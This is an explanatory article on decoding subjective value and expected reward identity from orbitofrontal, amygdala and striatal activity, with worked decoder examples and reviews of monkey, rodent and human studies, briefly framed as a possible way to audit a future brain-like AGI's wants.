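# Decoding learned value from brain activity, and auditing what a brain-like AGI wants

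## The three brain regions and what it means to decode value

Decoding learned value means estimating, from recordings of brain activity, how much an animal or a person wants something it has learned to expect. We usually judge what a creature wants by what it chooses. For example, a rat that walks past a water spout to reach a food hopper wants the food more, at least at that moment. Neuroscientists have tried to infer the same thing from brain activity instead of choices. They have had partial success, much of it in three regions: the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and the ventral striatum.

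Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, does not exist. But engineers might one day build an AGI on similar circuits, perhaps starting from PVLV, a computer model of the amygdala and ventral striatum by Randall O'Reilly and colleagues. The engineers could then look in the AGI's internal value signals for what it had come to want, without relying on its behaviour or on what it said it wanted.

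### Two rats, a tone and a light

An experimenter has taught two rats, one hungry and one thirsty, that a tone comes before food and a light comes before water. Food and water are *unconditioned stimuli* (US), which a rat values without training. The tone and the light meant nothing to the rats at first, but each became a *conditioned stimulus* (CS) by reliably coming before a US. Hunger and thirst are *drives*, internal needs that raise the value of whatever meets them.

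When the tone sounds, both rats expect food, so the *outcome identity*, which reward is coming, is the same for both. The *subjective value* of that outcome, how much the individual wants it, is high for the hungry rat and low for the thirsty one. An outcome also has a *drive-specific value*, its value with respect to a single drive. A large meal lowers the value of food with respect to hunger but leaves the value of water with respect to thirst roughly unchanged.

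Behavioural tests can separate the expectation of a particular reward from a general urge to act. *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* reviews one such test, in which rats learn that two cues predict two different foods, and separately that two levers earn those foods. Each cue then makes a rat favour the lever that earns the matching food. Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala lose this selectivity, although cues still make them work harder. A decoder could pick up either the specific expectation or the general urge, so an experimenter has to know which one is in the recording.

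Subjective value also needs a unit. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, get one from trade-offs. If a person is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate ice cream and two scoops of vanilla, the two have equal subjective value, and (assuming value grows in proportion to quantity) one can measure chocolate in scoops of vanilla. The same method accounts for delay, effort and the chance of getting nothing. Reading value from the brain therefore still requires watching choices, because they supply the scale on which the experimenter trains the decoder. Once trained, the decoder can estimate value at moments when the animal is not choosing.

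### The circuit

The amygdala is a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe. Its basolateral part (BLA) receives heavy input from the sensory thalamus and sensory cortex, so signals about the tone and the food can meet there. According to *Amygdala-cortical collaboration*, the BLA links a particular reward to the cue that predicts it and to the bodily state in which the reward is worth having. Connections run one way from the BLA to the central amygdala and the striatum, and both ways between the BLA and the orbitofrontal cortex.

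The central amygdala is closer to the output side. It projects to the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and other bodily needs, and to parts of the brainstem, according to *Topographic Mesocortex-Amygdalar Projections Expand the Molecular and Functional Model*. Researchers long associated it mainly with fear, but it also contains cells that influence eating and drinking. In *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits*, Fermani, Chang and colleagues (2025) used light to activate genetically marked cells in the medial part of the central amygdala. Activating cells with the marker Sst made mice drink but did not significantly increase their eating, while activating cells with the marker Htr2a promoted both. The mice drank more even when they already had enough water, and silencing either group made thirsty mice drink less. So at least some of the division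 between drives is present in the anatomy, at the level of cell types.

The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. It receives processed information from taste, smell, touch, sight and hearing, and has two-way connections with the amygdala and the hypothalamus. Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, places it one stage beyond the sensory areas. Feeding an animal until it is full reduces the OFC's response to the food to zero but barely changes the response in those earlier areas. That is a good reason to look for value in the OFC rather than in, say, the primary taste cortex. The rodent OFC lacks a type of layered cortex that primates have and corresponds to only some portions of the primate region, so a result from rats may not carry over to monkeys or people.

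The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, is the lower part of the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex. The chapter *Neuroanatomy of Reward* (2011) notes that both the upper and lower striatum receive input from the cortex, thalamus and brainstem, but only the lower part also receives dense input from the amygdala and hippocampus. OFC fibres end in the central and lateral zones of the ventral striatum. The ventral striatum sends its output mainly to the ventral pallidum and the midbrain areas that contain the dopamine cells, and its inner "shell" also projects to the lateral hypothalamus.

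Dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, project mainly to the ventral striatum. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence that brief bursts of firing in these cells signal *reward prediction error*, the reward received minus the reward expected. The first time food follows a tone, the burst comes with the food. After training, it comes with the tone, and if the food then fails to arrive, firing dips below its normal rate. These cells receive input from the amygdala, hypothalamus and striatum, so their bursts result from valuations made elsewhere in the circuit and also act as a signal for changing them.

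### What the instruments measure

A thin electrode beside a neuron picks up its action potentials, the electrical spikes it uses to signal other cells. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* explains that the equipment samples the voltage at least 20,000 times a second and can time a spike to within a millisecond. The method is direct, but it usually records a sparse set of the more active cells, and following the same cells from one day to the next is hard.

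Calcium imaging is better at those things. Experimenters make neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires, and film many neurons at once. They can film only neurons of one genetic type, and can return to the same cells over days of learning. However, the time resolution is lower. Most studies record between 1 and 30 frames a second, and *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* describes the glow as a delayed, smoothed and distorted version of the spikes.

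Researchers can only rarely put electrodes inside a human brain, and most opportunities come from patients with epilepsy, whose surgeons implant electrodes to locate the source of seizures. Sometimes these electrodes pick up single neurons. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* cites recordings from the human BLA in which firing rates were linearly related to the money that patients bid for foods. More often the electrodes pick up the summed voltage of the surrounding tissue. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, fast fluctuations of that voltage in the OFC and many other sites grew with the value that patients put on snacks. Such recordings are also fast enough to examine the order of events. In *Directional Influence between the Human Amygdala and Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Jenison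 (2014) recorded from both regions at once during food choices and found that influence ran mostly from the amygdala to the OFC before the patient revealed a choice. These studies are limited because surgeons place the electrodes according to clinical need and because the patients have a brain disorder.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and covers the whole brain. According to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, it measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, in blocks of tissue usually several millimetres across, and the response peaks about four to five seconds after the event. Each block holds a great many neurons. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe OFC cells that fire more as value rises and others that fire less, so an average over both kinds could stay flat even when the individual cells carry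 plenty of information. They also warn that the fMRI signal from the central OFC is often weak or distorted, so a negative result there is hard to interpret. The striatum poses a different problem, because no clear boundary separates its ventral part from the rest, as Haber and Knutson (2010) point out in *The Reward Circuit*.

### From activity to value

We can relate a good recording to value in two directions. An *encoding* model predicts activity from value. For example, it might predict that a neuron fires two more spikes per second for every extra unit of value. A *decoding* model predicts value from activity, usually that of many neurons together. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) treats decoding as an ordinary statistical problem, which is regression if the target is a quantity such as value and classification if it is a category such as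 food or water.

The simplest decoder is linear:

v = w·r + b

Here r is the list of firing rates, w is a list of weights, one per neuron, and b is a constant. For three neurons, v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + b. Training the decoder means choosing w and b to minimize the sum of the squared differences between its estimates and the known values.

A decoder has to use the same neurons throughout, so in this example the experimenter records from one rat, which is hungry in one session and thirsty in another. The values come from the rat's choices and are on a scale from 0 to 10. The firing rates, in spikes per second, are invented.

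| State and cue | Value | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, tone | 8 | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| Hungry, light | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Thirsty, tone | 2 | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| Thirsty, light | 8 | 18 | 8 | 2 |

The solution is w = (0.5, −0.25, 0) and b = 1. For the hungry rat hearing the tone, 0.5 × 22 − 0.25 × 16 + 0 × 10 + 1 = 8, and the same w and b also give the correct values for the other three rows.

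A decoder can give a nonzero weight to a neuron that doesn't encode the variable being decoded. Only neuron 1's rate varies with value, but it also fires four extra spikes for the tone. Neuron 2 distinguishes tone from light and carries no information about value, but it gets a weight of −0.25 because subtracting a quarter of its rate cancels the tone's effect on neuron 1. Neuron 3 follows hunger and gets a weight of zero.

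Real decoders don't have to be linear. Glaser and colleagues decoded activity from the motor cortex, somatosensory cortex and hippocampus, and found that neural networks and combinations of models were more accurate than traditional methods. A linear decoder has the advantage when the true relation is close to linear, because it then needs less data or tolerates more noise.

### Testing the decoder

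The perfect fit in the table provides no evidence, because with four rows and four adjustable numbers, the model could fit any four figures in the value column equally well. This is an extreme case of *overfitting*, in which a model captures accidents of its training data. The remedy is to test the model on data not used in training.

Suppose we test the decoder on two new trials. When the rat is hungry and the tone plays, the neurons fire at 20, 17 and 9, and the decoder estimates a value of 6.75, while the true value is 8. When the rat is thirsty and the tone plays, they fire at 11, 15 and 3, and the decoder estimates 2.75, while the true value is 2. Always guessing the average value, 5, would miss by 3 both times, so the decoder beats this simple baseline. In practice, researchers hold back many more than two trials for testing. *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large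 Retinal Population* fitted a linear decoder to 40 minutes of an hour-long recording and tested it on the other 20. A common alternative is to split the data into ten parts and test on each in turn, training on the other nine.

A decoder that sorts trials into two equally common classes would get 50 per cent correct by guessing, which is called the *chance level*. With a small sample, a decoder can score higher than that by luck. *Visuo-frontal interactions during social learning in freely moving macaques* therefore also trained decoders on the same recordings with shuffled labels, to measure directly how well a decoder does when the labels have no real relationship to the brain activity.

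However, a decoder can do well on held-out trials by reading something that merely correlates with value in those trials. A decoder trained on neuron 3 alone, using only the two tone trials in the table, is v = 0.75r₃ + 0.5. It is off by 0.75 on each of the two new tone trials, slightly better overall than the three-neuron decoder. But neuron 3 tracks hunger, which correlates with value when the cue is the tone. On the light trials, the same decoder gives 8 where the value is 2 and 2 where the value is 8.

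Training a decoder on one set of cues or conditions and testing it on another is called *cross-decoding*. It works better with neuron 1. A decoder trained on neuron 1's responses in the tone trials predicts values of 0 and 6 for the light trials, where the true values are 2 and 8, so it ranks the values correctly but each prediction is 2 too low.

Something like this partial success also occurs in real brains. In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) analysed 929 neurons from five regions in macaques, including the OFC and ventral striatum. The monkeys chose between two gambles for juice, one on the left of a screen and one on the right. The researchers estimated the subjective value of each gamble from the monkeys' choices, trained a classifier to tell high from low value on left offers, and tested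 it on right offers. It did better than chance in both the OFC and the ventral striatum, so it cannot have relied only on position. But the activity patterns for value on the left and right matched only in part. Johnston and colleagues think this mismatch helps the animal, because a completely shared code would leave it unclear which value belonged to which side when the animal has two offers in mind.

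How much a cross-decoding result proves depends on what the experimenter changed. Moving the offers from left to right rules out position as the explanation, but not, for example, arousal or a plan to move, either of which could vary with value on both sides of the screen.

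## Subjective value in orbitofrontal neurons

Much of what neuroscientists know about value signals in single OFC neurons comes from experiments in which monkeys choose between juices. Juice works well because the experimenter can vary its type and amount separately. A monkey that prefers grape juice to peppermint tea will still choose the tea if offered enough of it, and the amount needed to switch its choice gives the value of one drink in units of the other.

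### Measuring value in drops of juice

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2006. *Choices, Values and Neurons* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2010) describes a trial. The monkey fixes its eyes on the centre of a screen for 1.5 seconds. Two groups of coloured squares then appear, one on each side. The colour shows the type of juice, and the number of squares shows the number of drops. After one to two seconds, a signal prompts the monkey to look towards the group it wants, and the juice arrives 0.75 seconds after it does so. The amounts on offer and the side on which each juice appears vary unpredictably from trial to trial.

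By convention, A is the juice that the monkey prefers when the amounts are equal. If the experimenter plots how often the monkey chooses B against the ratio of B to A on offer, the result is an S-shaped *choice curve*. At one drop of each, the monkey almost never takes B. At ten drops of B to one of A, it almost always does. Somewhere in between is the *indifference point*, the ratio at which the monkey takes each juice half the time. One convenient formula for such a curve is

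P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[ln(b/a) − ln ρ]))

where a and b are the numbers of drops on offer, ρ is the indifference point, and η is the steepness of the curve, which is greater in a more consistent monkey. In a session that Padoa-Schioppa (2011), in *Neurobiology of economic choice*, uses as an example, the fitted curve gave ρ = 4.1, or 1A = 4.1B. With an invented steepness of 4, the formula predicts that this monkey would choose B on 22 per cent of trials at a ratio of 3:1 and on 82 per cent at 6:1.

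Suppose for simplicity that the monkey values one drop of A as much as four drops of B, and that value is proportional to quantity. Two drops of A are then worth eight drops of B, so if the monkey has to choose between 2A and 6B, it should usually take 2A, even though 6B is three times as much liquid.

The exchange rate depends on the pair of juices, differs between monkeys, and can change within a monkey as its thirst changes. The experimenter therefore has to measure the choices and record the neurons in the same session, because a rate measured a week earlier could give the wrong value for nearly every offer.

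### Three types of cell

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from the central part of the OFC and compared each neuron's firing with many candidate variables, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, three variables explained the population's activity significantly better than the others. The firing rate of *offer value* cells varies with the value of one juice, whether or not the monkey chooses it. The firing rate of *chosen value* cells varies with the value of whatever the monkey chooses. *Chosen juice* cells, which the early papers call "taste" cells, fire at one rate when the monkey chooses juice A and at another when it chooses juice B, regardless of the amount.

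The table shows what each type would encode on four trials if 1A = 4B. All values are in drops of B.

| Offer | Usual choice | Offer value A cell | Offer value B cell | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A or 2B | 1A | 4 | 2 | 4 | A |
| 2A or 6B | 2A | 8 | 6 | 8 | A |
| 1A or 6B | 6B | 4 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 2A or 10B | 10B | 8 | 10 | 10 | B |

A decoder that reads only chosen value cells could estimate how much the monkey values the drink it is about to take, but not which drink it is. The experimenter needs offer value cells to learn how much the monkey wants drink A when it is about to take drink B.

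Both value types are common. A later analysis of this experiment and a second one covered 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses. Responses were counted separately in each time window, such as the half-second after the offer, so one neuron can contribute several, and the figures don't translate directly into shares of cells. Response types also differ in timing, with the chosen juice signal strongest at the end of the trial, after the choice.

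None of the three cell types depended on where things were on the screen. A cell encoding the offer value of apple juice fired the same way whether the juice was on the left or the right, and a chosen value cell fired the same way whether the animal looked left or right. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) gave mice a similar choice between juices and found matching groups of cells, but the mouse cells encoded value by position. A decoder trained on a mouse would therefore need to learn where each juice was, as well as which juice the mouse preferred.

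Barretto-García, Tu and Padoa-Schioppa (2024) note that most earlier studies used choices between two options that differed in only two ways, such as juice type and amount. This leaves open how the OFC handles more complex choices, so they examined choices among three options.

### Preference or volume

A single session is not enough to determine whether an offer value cell encodes value or volume. More drops of apple juice are worth more to the monkey, so the cell's firing would rise with the number of drops in either case. A chosen value cell is more useful for distinguishing the two, because the monkey sometimes chooses juice A and sometimes juice B, and a drop of A is worth more to it than a drop of B.

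Suppose a neuron's firing rate is c + kV, where V is the chosen value in drops of B. When the monkey chooses n drops of B, V = n and the rate rises by k per drop; when it chooses n drops of A, V = ρn and the rate rises by kρ per drop. Dividing the second slope by the first gives ρ. A neuron that encodes value should therefore give the same exchange rate as the monkey's choices, while a neuron that encodes volume should give a ratio of 1 whatever the monkey prefers.

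In one session the monkey's choices gave 1A = 3.2B, and the slopes of a single chosen value cell gave a ratio of 3.0 ± 1.4. The two ratios are close, but the margin of error is wide and a ratio of 1 is not far outside it. The comparison across many cells and sessions is much stronger evidence, because the ratio of the slopes tended to be higher in sessions where the monkey's exchange rate was higher.

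A group in Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory had suggested that the apparent value signals in several studies, including this one, might reflect features of the rewards rather than their value. In *Correction*, McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) noted that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had argued categorically against that reading, and called the match between slopes and preferences by far the most powerful argument for their view. McDannald and colleagues still allowed that the neurons could be encoding diverse features of the two juices. But features such as sweetness stay the same from one session to the next, so if a monkey's preference between the same two juices shifts and the slopes shift with it, a purely sensory code would not easily account for the change.

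Other laboratories have studied the same question with different trade-offs. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that Joni Wallis and colleagues found OFC neurons that tracked how much monkeys valued juice after accounting for delay or effort, and that Karli Watson and Michael Platt found neurons that tracked value when monkeys chose between more juice and seeing a picture of another monkey. Juice and a picture have no physical quantity in common, so the neurons in the second experiment cannot be encoding volume.

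Wolfram Schultz's laboratory used bundles of two kinds of reward and found sets of bundles that a monkey chose equally often, even when one had more of the first reward and less of the second. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a page from the laboratory, reports that single neurons responded similarly to equally preferred bundles despite the different amounts of juice. They responded more strongly to a preferred bundle even when it contained less of one reward. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports a weaker version of this pattern in rats. About as many orbitofrontal neurons encoded the size of a reward as its subjective value, but subjective value had the larger effect on their firing. Subjective value did not have the larger effect in the dorsomedial striatum, which was recorded for comparison.

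A value signal should also stay the same when the alternative changes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested this in 2008 with three juices, offered two at a time, recording 557 neurons over 124 sessions. A cell that encoded the value of juice C did so whether the other juice was A or B. They called this *menu invariance*. It implies that if a monkey values 1A as much as 2B, and 1B as much as 3C, it should value 1A as much as 6C. The monkeys' exchange rates did multiply in this way, within statistical error. If the value of C had depended on the other juice offered, a monkey could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single list of values would have described what it wanted.

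These findings are good evidence that the firing follows preference in these tasks. They don't show that representing value is the OFC's main function, and some neuroscientists doubt that it represents value as such at all. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* uses the name "value theory" for the view that the OFC represents the values of options. The OFC also carries information about which particular reward is coming, as the chosen juice cells suggest.

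### Why many neurons are better than one

The number of spikes a neuron fires for the same offer varies from trial to trial. Suppose a neuron fires two extra spikes for each unit of value, but the count varies randomly with a standard deviation of four spikes. An estimate of value from that neuron on a single trial will typically be wrong by about two units, which makes it of little use if offers range from 0 to 5. Averaging the estimates from 100 such neurons reduces the typical error by a factor of √100, to 0.2 units, if their random variations are independent.

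Real neurons, however, share some of their variation, and averaging cannot remove the shared part. If the correlation between each pair of neurons is 0.1, the typical error with 100 neurons is about 0.66 units instead of 0.2, and adding more neurons cannot reduce the error of a simple average below about 0.63. A decoder can sometimes do better with weights that cancel out the shared variation.

Neurons also differ in more systematic ways. *Autocorrelation structure at rest predicts value correlates of single neurons* found that some of the 214 OFC neurons it examined followed chosen value closely, while others followed it weakly or not at all. O'Neill and Schultz (2018), in *Predictive coding of the statistical parameters of uncertain rewards by orbitofrontal neurons*, found that mostly separate groups of neurons encoded the expected value, probability and risk of uncertain rewards. An experimenter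 who recorded from the probability neurons could mistake their signal for one of value.

Schultz and Simone Ferrari-Toniolo studied this problem with a test from economics, the *continuity axiom*. Suppose that a monkey prefers a large drink to a medium one, and a medium one to a small one. The axiom holds that there must be some gamble between the large and the small drink that the monkey likes exactly as much as the medium drink for certain. If p is the probability of winning the large drink in that gamble, then

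v(medium) = p × v(large) + (1 − p) × v(small)

We can set the value of the large drink at 1 and that of the small drink at 0, because the scale is arbitrary. The value of the medium drink is then p. If the monkey is indifferent at p = 0.6, the medium drink is worth 0.6, even if it contains half as much juice as the large one. Unlike the conversion between juices, this method doesn't assume that value grows in proportion to quantity, but it does assume that the monkey treats a probability of 0.6 as 0.6. Monkeys, like people, tend to distort probabilities, so *Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals*, the published version of their study, allows for nonlinear weighting of both magnitude and probability.

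The axiom can be used to test whether a neuron encodes subjective value. Such a neuron should fire equally for the medium drink and for the gamble at p = 0.6, where the monkey is indifferent, and its firing for the gamble should be lower at a lower p and higher at a higher one. The preprint *Reliable population signal of subjective economic value from unreliable neurons* (Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz, 2021) reports that most individual OFC neurons did not match the monkeys' choices in this way, but the signal from the population as a whole did. For example, one neuron might fire equally for the drink and the gamble at p = 0.4, and another might do so at p = 0.8. Neither matches the monkey's choices, but if their firing rises equally steeply with p, their summed firing is equal for the two options at p = 0.6. A companion study, *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity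 axiom*, applies the same test to amygdala neurons.

A population can also keep several variables separate even when each of its neurons mixes them. Suppose one neuron's rate is value plus choice and another's is value minus choice, where choice is +1 for accepting an offer and −1 for refusing it. The sum of the two rates depends only on value, and the difference depends only on choice. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) found something like this in macaques weighing costs against benefits. Different weighted sums of the same population's activity gave the value of the offer, the monkey's choice and the reward it expected.

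### Following a single decision

So far, the decoder has used data from a whole trial or many trials. In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis (2016) tried to track OFC activity during individual decisions, as the monkeys made them.

The monkeys first learned that different pictures predicted rewards of four different values. On some trials only one picture appeared, so it was clear which value the neural activity belonged to. Rich and Wallis used these trials to train a linear classifier, which estimates the probability of each value from the activity of simultaneously recorded neurons. With no information, it would give each value a probability of 25 per cent.

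They then applied the classifier to trials with two pictures, in bins of 20 milliseconds. A neuron firing at ten spikes per second produces an average of 0.2 spikes per bin and, if the spikes come at random, is silent in about four bins out of five. One neuron would therefore be almost no help. On each trial, one of the four values belonged to the picture the monkey would choose and another to the picture it would reject. The other two values belonged to neither picture, so their probabilities showed how often the classifier detected a value by mistake.

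The activity briefly resembled the pattern for one of the two pictures, then the pattern for the other, and sometimes switched back. Averaging over many trials would have hidden these switches, because their timing varied from trial to trial. The pattern for the picture the monkey eventually chose was stronger overall. The monkey tended to decide quickly when that pattern was strong and the other was weak, and to take longer when both were strong.

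The switching that Rich and Wallis decoded may reflect a monkey deliberating, but some of it could come from the method. A classifier applied to noisy 20-millisecond bins will switch between answers to some extent even if the underlying activity is a steady mixture of both patterns. The link between switching and slow decisions is the hardest part of the result to attribute to the method, because there is no obvious reason why such noise would produce it.

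Vincent McGinty and Shira Lupkin (2023), in *Behavioral read-out from population value signals in primate orbitofrontal cortex*, asked whether a decoded value could predict a choice better than the offers alone. The comparison matters because a decoder could estimate value very accurately just by recognising what is on the screen, in which case it would give the experimenter no new information.

In earlier work on vision, William Newsome had found that small fluctuations in the firing of motion-sensitive neurons correlated with a monkey's judgements of which way something was moving. This led McGinty and Lupkin to look for a similar link between value and choice (Fadelli, 2023, *New insight on the role of the primate orbitofrontal cortex*). They recorded many OFC neurons at once and estimated value on each trial as a weighted sum of their activity.

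Suppose a monkey is offered 1A and 4B a hundred times and chooses each about fifty times. The offers are the same every time, so they cannot explain why its choices vary. If the decoded value of A is a little higher on the trials when the monkey chooses A, the neural signal contains information about the decision that the offers do not. McGinty and Lupkin found that fluctuations in the decoded values did explain some of the variation in choices. For reading preferences from the brain, this is more useful than a high score for recognising offers. It is still a correlation, and attention or tiredness could affect both the signal and the choice. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* used electrical stimulation to test for a causal link.

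Gaze direction also complicates the decoding of value. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Value Signals Depend on Fixation Location during Free Viewing*, McGinty, Rangel and Newsome (2016) let monkeys look around freely while a reward cue was on the screen. OFC neurons signalled the distance between the monkey's gaze and the cue nearly as strongly as they signalled the cue's value, and in some cells the value signal grew when the monkey looked straight at the cue. A rise in decoded value may therefore mean only that the animal has looked at the object, and an experimenter can't rule this out without recording eye movements.

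### Equal firing, unequal value

A monkey's choices may be worth a few drops of juice in one session and many more in another, but a neuron can fire only so fast. OFC neurons deal with this by *range adaptation*: when the range of values on offer widens, each unit of value has a smaller effect on the firing rate. Padoa-Schioppa's formula for it is

r = c₀ + Δ × V/ΔV

Here r is the firing rate, c₀ is the rate at zero value, Δ is the neuron's range of firing rates, V is the value, and ΔV is the range of available values.

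A neuron with c₀ = 5 and Δ = 20 spikes per second fires at 5 + 20 × 1/2 = 15 spikes per second for an offer worth 1 in a block of trials where values run from 0 to 2. In a block where values run from 0 to 10, the same neuron fires at 7 spikes per second for an offer worth 1 and at 15 for an offer worth 5.

A decoder trained in the first block would learn the rule v = (r − 5)/10. In the second block it would decode a value of 5 as 1 and a value of 10 as 2. Its estimates would still correlate perfectly with the true values within that block, so a correlation test alone would not reveal the error. But anyone who used the decoder to compare the two blocks would conclude that the monkey wanted the best offer in each equally, when the second was worth five times as much as the first.

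Adaptation also takes time. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that neurons adapt partly from one trial to the next, but seem to need at least 10 to 20 trials to adapt fully. Adaptation may never be complete. In *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) found that the neurons adjusted to only part of the change in range. Multiplying the decoded values by the range on offer, as if adaptation were complete, would overcorrect. A safer method is to include some offers of known value in every condition and use them to recalibrate the decoder.

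The monkey's own brain has a similar problem. Suppose one drop of A is worth two drops of B, and offers go up to five drops of A and four drops of B. If the monkey is offered one drop of A or two drops of B, the cells for A would be a fifth of the way up their range and the cells for B would be halfway up theirs. If the brain just compared the two rates, it would choose B, even though the offers are worth the same. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* tested this and found that changing the range of offers did not change the monkeys' preferences. Some later stage of the decision circuit must correct for the adaptation, so the firing of offer value cells does not, on its own, fully show how much the monkey wants something.

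People show signs of the same adaptation. In *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, volunteers in an fMRI scanner chose between a fixed immediate payment and various later payments, whose values covered a narrow range in one condition and a wide range in the other. Activity followed subjective value in several regions, including the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In all of these regions, the evidence was consistent with a smaller response per unit of value when the range was wide.

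Electrodes in patients with epilepsy give a closer view of the human OFC. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* found some OFC sites where the signal followed the value of the current snack and others where the value of snacks patients had seen earlier also affected it. Both kinds of signal were present at the same time. A decoder with access to only the second kind could give the same snack different values depending on what came before it, even if the patient's opinion of the snack had not changed.

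## Decoding which reward is expected

A decoder could estimate value perfectly and still not show what an animal wants. An animal with a decoded value of 8 could be expecting food, water or something else. Chosen value cells in monkeys have this limitation, because their activity reflects how much the chosen reward is worth but not which reward it is.

Kahnt (2022), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making*, gives the example of someone who values pizza and spaghetti equally but, when expecting pizza, will still notice if spaghetti arrives. Someone who had pizza for lunch may not want it again for dinner, and needs to know which meal is coming to avoid it. A reward's identity can also influence a choice directly. Charbonneau and Rich (2026), in *Wanting this, not that*, describe a child who sees a restaurant's logo from the car and wants that restaurant's food,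 even if the food at home is just as good.

To find outcome identity in the brain, an experimenter has to hold value constant. Otherwise, a decoder that distinguishes orange from popcorn may only be detecting which one the participant prefers.

### Two odours, equally liked

Thorsten Kahnt's laboratory holds value constant by using food odours as rewards. In a 2015 experiment, James Howard, Kahnt and colleagues chose one sweet and one savoury odour for each participant, matched on that participant's pleasantness ratings. They then diluted each odour to make a weaker version that participants liked less, which gave them four rewards. The two strong odours differed in identity but were matched in value, and diluting an odour lowered its value without changing its identity.

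Each odour had its own visual symbol. The researchers analysed the fMRI response to the symbols, so they were decoding the odour a participant expected rather than one they were already smelling. Kahnt argues that using two foods makes this a stricter test than comparing food with money, for example. People can prepare differently for rewards from different categories, and a decoder might detect the preparation instead of the expected reward.

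The same approach works in monkeys. In *Spatiotemporal dynamics of information encoding revealed in orbitofrontal high-gamma*, each of eight pictures predicted either one of four amounts of juice or one of four amounts of a secondary reinforcer, which has value only through learning. The researchers adjusted the amounts until the monkeys liked the two rewards about equally at each of the four levels.

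### Comparing patterns of activity

Each block of tissue in an fMRI scan is a *voxel*. Averaging activity over a whole region can hide differences between its voxels, so *multivoxel pattern analysis* compares patterns of activity across them.

In this invented example, the region has four voxels. The first two rows are *templates*, the average patterns from many earlier trials in which a symbol predicted orange or popcorn. The third row is the pattern from a new trial in which the symbol predicts orange.

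| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange template | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Popcorn template | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| New trial | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

The averages are identical, so they carry no information about the odour. To compare the patterns, we calculate the correlation between the new trial, x, and each template, y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

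The correlation is 0.6 with the orange template and −0.2 with the popcorn template. The trial's score is the correlation with the same identity minus the correlation with the different identity, which is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. If the region carried no information about the expected odour, the scores would average about zero over many trials. Doubling the activity of all four voxels would leave both correlations unchanged, so a general rise in activity, perhaps from arousal, can't produce a positive score by itself.

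Howard and Kahnt (2018), in *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations*, used a version of this method on three scanning runs. They estimated each voxel's response to the symbols. Then they made templates from two runs and correlated them with single trials from the third. They repeated this until they had tested on each run once.

Howard and Kahnt converted each correlation to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], a standard transformation that makes correlations better suited to averaging and statistical tests. They then averaged the z scores for each participant and tested whether these averages differed from zero across the group. They repeated the whole procedure in a small sphere of voxels around each point in turn. This method, called a *searchlight*, produces a map of where the information is. It also involves a very large number of tests, some of which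 will come out significant by chance, so the researchers have to apply a stricter threshold.

### The lateral and medial OFC

In the 2015 experiment, patterns in the lateral OFC (towards the side of the head), anterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus differed depending on which of the two odours was expected. Patterns in the medial OFC, near the midline, reflected the value of the expected odour, whichever odour it was. This suggests that experimenters should look in the medial OFC to find out how good the expected reward is, and in the lateral OFC to find out what it is.

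The medial pattern could have reflected expected intensity rather than expected value, because the better-liked odours were also stronger. But experiments without this problem have also found a general value signal near the midline. McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty (2013), in *Category-dependent and category-independent goal-value codes in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found a value code in the medial prefrontal cortex that did not depend on the type of item on offer. Further down, in the medial OFC, they found value codes that did depend on it. The division between general value and particular rewards may therefore not correspond exactly to the division between the medial and lateral OFC.

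A different account links the two areas to success and failure. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* cites a study of 1,140 people in which winning money or sweets activated the medial OFC and not winning activated the lateral OFC. This finding concerns the overall level of activity and is compatible with Kahnt's, because the lateral OFC could become more active after a disappointment and still show different patterns for orange and popcorn.

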